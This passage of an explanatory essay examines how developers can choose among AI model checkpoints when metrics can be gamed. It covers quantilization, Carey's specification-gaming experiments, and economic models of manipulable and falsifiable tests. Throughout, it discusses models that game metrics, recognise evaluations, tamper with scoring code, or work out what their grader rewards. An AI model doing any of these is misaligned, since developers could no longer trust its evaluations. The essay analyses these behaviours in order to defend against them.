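With twenty checkpoints and q = 25%, the developer picks one of the five highest scorers at random. Each of those five has a one in five chance of being picked, compared with one in twenty if the developer ignored the scores. The rule therefore makes any checkpoint at most four times as likely to be chosen, or 1/q times in general. If a share p of the checkpoints game the metric, the chance that the chosen one does is at most p/q.

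The next table gives this limit for twenty independent candidates when p is 2%. To show the tradeoff, it also gives the chosen candidate's average score, in standard deviations above the pool's mean, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Pick at random from | Chance of gaming, at most | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The top scorer only | 33% | 1.87 |
| The top 2 | 20% | 1.64 |
| The top 5 | 8% | 1.21 |
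| The top 10 | 4% | 0.77 |
| All 20 | 2% | 0 |

Picking at random from the top five cuts the worst-case chance of gaming by three quarters and gives up about a third of the advantage in score. This is a good trade if gaming is rare but serious. If gaming is small and spread across the whole pool, the rule just weakens selection for quality and gaming in the same proportion. In the earlier bell-curve example with 220 problems, the winner was 1.00 points above the pool's average in quality and 0.25 in gaming. A random pick from the top five would be 0.65 above in quality and 0.16 in gaming, so the ratio stays at 4 to 1.

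Taylor's result concerns harm that the score leaves out. According to *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, choosing from the top 10% has at most ten times the expected harm of choosing from the original distribution. Quantilization is the best of the rules that limit harm in this way. The original distribution might be the actions that people usually take. For a developer choosing a checkpoint, it is the pool of checkpoints, so the rule offers little protection when much of the pool already games the metric.

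MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and repeated selection is a problem for developers too. If a large search keeps the top quarter of models in each round and refills the pool with faithful copies of them, the share of models that game the metrics can grow from 2% to 8% in the first round and 32% in the second. After a third round, the calculated maximum exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the share.

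### When the limit fails

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what quantilization guarantees about true performance. For checkpoints, ignoring luck, suppose gaming never lowers a score and adds at most k points on average across the pool. Even if all the gaming were in the top-scoring share q, it would add at most k/q points on average there. A checkpoint picked at random from that share therefore has an expected quality of at least its expected score minus k/q.

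For example, if 2% of candidates gain 5 points by gaming, k is 0.1. Choosing from the top quarter then loses at most 0.4 points to gaming on average, while taking the top scorer of twenty could lose up to 2 by the same formula.

The guarantee weakens if the metric underrates some candidates, because their low scores can offset other candidates' inflated scores in the average. If the metric can underrate a candidate by up to c points, the possible loss grows by (1 − q)c/q, which is 3c when q is 25%. Carey shows that if the underrating has no limit, only a random draw from the whole pool has any guarantee.

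Carey also tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In the first, a car had to leave a valley and reach a finish line, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game with a known trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring share of human demonstrations, while other agents trained directly on the flawed score.

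Agents that trained on the score gamed it in all three tasks and did poorly by the true measure. The quantilizers beat them every time. They clearly beat an agent that imitated all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, and only when they used the top 1%. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than that agent. The experiments support limiting how hard an agent optimizes a flawed score, but give only mixed support for using the score at all. They also tested training on selected demonstrations, not picking a finished model.

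### Giving less weight to scores that people can manipulate

Economists have studied a related problem in which people change their data to suit a decision rule. For example, websites adjust their text to rank higher in searches, and students prepare for the particular test colleges use. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) showed that a decision maker should commit in advance to giving such data less weight than will seem best once the data arrive.

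In a simple version of their model, each person has a true value v and a gaming ability g. The two are unrelated, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The decision maker sees x and estimates v as b × x. A larger weight b makes gaming more rewarding, so people respond with

x = v + b × g

The error in the estimate is b²g − (1 − b)v, and its average square is (1 − b)² + b⁴. A naive decision maker studies data from before anyone was gaming, finds that x equals v, and sets b to 1. The average squared error is then 1, the same as if the decision maker had ignored x.

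A decision maker who keeps refitting the weight b to the latest data settles at 0.68, the weight that best fits the data it produces, with an error of 0.32. The error is smallest, at 0.29, when the weight is 0.59. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely reduces accuracy on the existing data, but it makes people game less, which makes the data more informative. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, a weight of 0.74 would fit the new data best. The decision maker has to keep the weight at 0.59 anyway, because raising it would bring the gaming back.

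This differs from shrinkage, which reduces a score's weight because the score partly reflects luck. Frankel and Kartik's reason for a lower weight applies even with unlimited data. In their main model, the problem is that people differ in their ability to game the score. If everyone had the same ability, the decision maker could subtract its effect.

Multiplying every checkpoint's score by 0.59 wouldn't change which one is highest. But the result is useful to a developer who combines several metrics, because it supports giving less weight to those that are easier to manipulate. Google Cloud similarly advises lowering the weight of a part that the search exploits.

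### Tests that candidates can falsify at a cost

Some decisions have only two outcomes, such as releasing a model or holding it back. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) asked how to design a pass-or-fail test when the person taking it can fake a better result at a cost. Their main example is a car maker whose software lowers emissions only during official tests. Such software closely resembles a model that recognizes evaluations.

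Their best test sets a stricter standard than the one the tester wants. Suppose true quality runs from −1 to 1, the tester wants to pass anyone above 0, and a pass is worth 1 to the test taker. Faking an improvement takes away twice its size from that value. If the passing mark is 0, anyone between −0.5 and 0 gains by faking a pass. If the mark is 0.5, someone at −0.1 would lose 1.2 by faking and gives up, while someone at 0.2 loses only 0.6 and passes. The higher mark passes only those above 0, and it works because acceptable candidates below 0.5 also exaggerate.

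When faking takes less effort, even the strictest pass mark can't separate the two groups. Suppose the effort is only 0.8 times the size of the faked improvement, the mark is at its maximum of 1, and a pass is worth 1. Someone at −0.1 could then fake a pass with an effort of 0.88 and gain 0.12. The best test deters this by passing such a person 12% of the time if they don't fake. If faking takes no effort, the test is useful only if the tester can detect faking and give a result less credit the more the person has faked.

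*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an employer who tests a worker repeatedly before deciding to hire or fire. A bad worker sees each test before deciding whether to fake the result. The need to deter faking limits how intensively the employer can test. An employer who can commit to a plan keeps the test the same throughout probation, even when nearly certain whether the worker is good or bad.

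### Whether models respond to the rule

All three economic results assume that whoever takes the test responds to the rule and that faking takes effort or resources. A finished checkpoint usually doesn't respond to the rule, because its parameters are fixed and it gives the same answers even if the developer changes a metric's weight after training. In a single choice among twenty finished checkpoints, giving a metric less weight can still change which one is selected, but it can't reduce how much any of them games the metrics.

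The assumption is more realistic when the selection rule affects which candidates are produced. In AlphaEvolve or a prompt loop, later versions descend from those that scored well, so a trick that earns fewer points spreads more slowly. The same is true when a metric is both the training reward and the basis for choosing a checkpoint. Developers also respond to the rule. If a leaderboard lets companies test many variants and publish the best, as Chatbot Arena did, they have a reason to make more.

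A finished model can also respond to the selection procedure if it works out what its grader rewards, as some of OpenAI's training checkpoints try to do. Mallen's hypothetical model that wants to be deployed would have a motive to work this out.

It is less clear what deters a model from faking. A longer answer uses more computing, but the developer usually pays for that. A penalty in training can be a deterrent if it makes the model less likely to try a trick. If little deters faking, Perez-Richet and Skreta's result implies that the developer should work on detecting it, since a stricter passing mark won't help much.

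### The procedures compared

The table sets the main procedures against the four sources of inflation.

| Procedure | Lucky items | Grader flaws | Test recognition | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same metric on fresh items | Measures it | Misses them | Misses it | Reveals it only if it doesn't recur |
| Scoring outside the candidate's reach | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocks edits to the code and the log |
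| Rerunning the winner with clean code | No effect on the same items | No effect | No effect | Reveals an altered number |
| Trusted metric on the winner | Measures it together with gaming | Measures them if it doesn't share them | Measures it if the trusted metric doesn't look like a test | Measures its effect if the candidate can't alter this metric too |
| Veto by a reserved metric | Rejects some lucky winners | Works if the two metrics have different flaws | Works if the candidate can't recognize the reserved test | Works if the candidate can't alter the reserved score |
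| Random choice from the top share q | Reduces it | Limits the chance of picking an exploiter to p/q | Same limit | Same limit |
| Less weight on manipulable metrics | No direct effect | Reduces their influence, and the gaming itself if candidates respond | Same | Reduces the gain from altering that metric |
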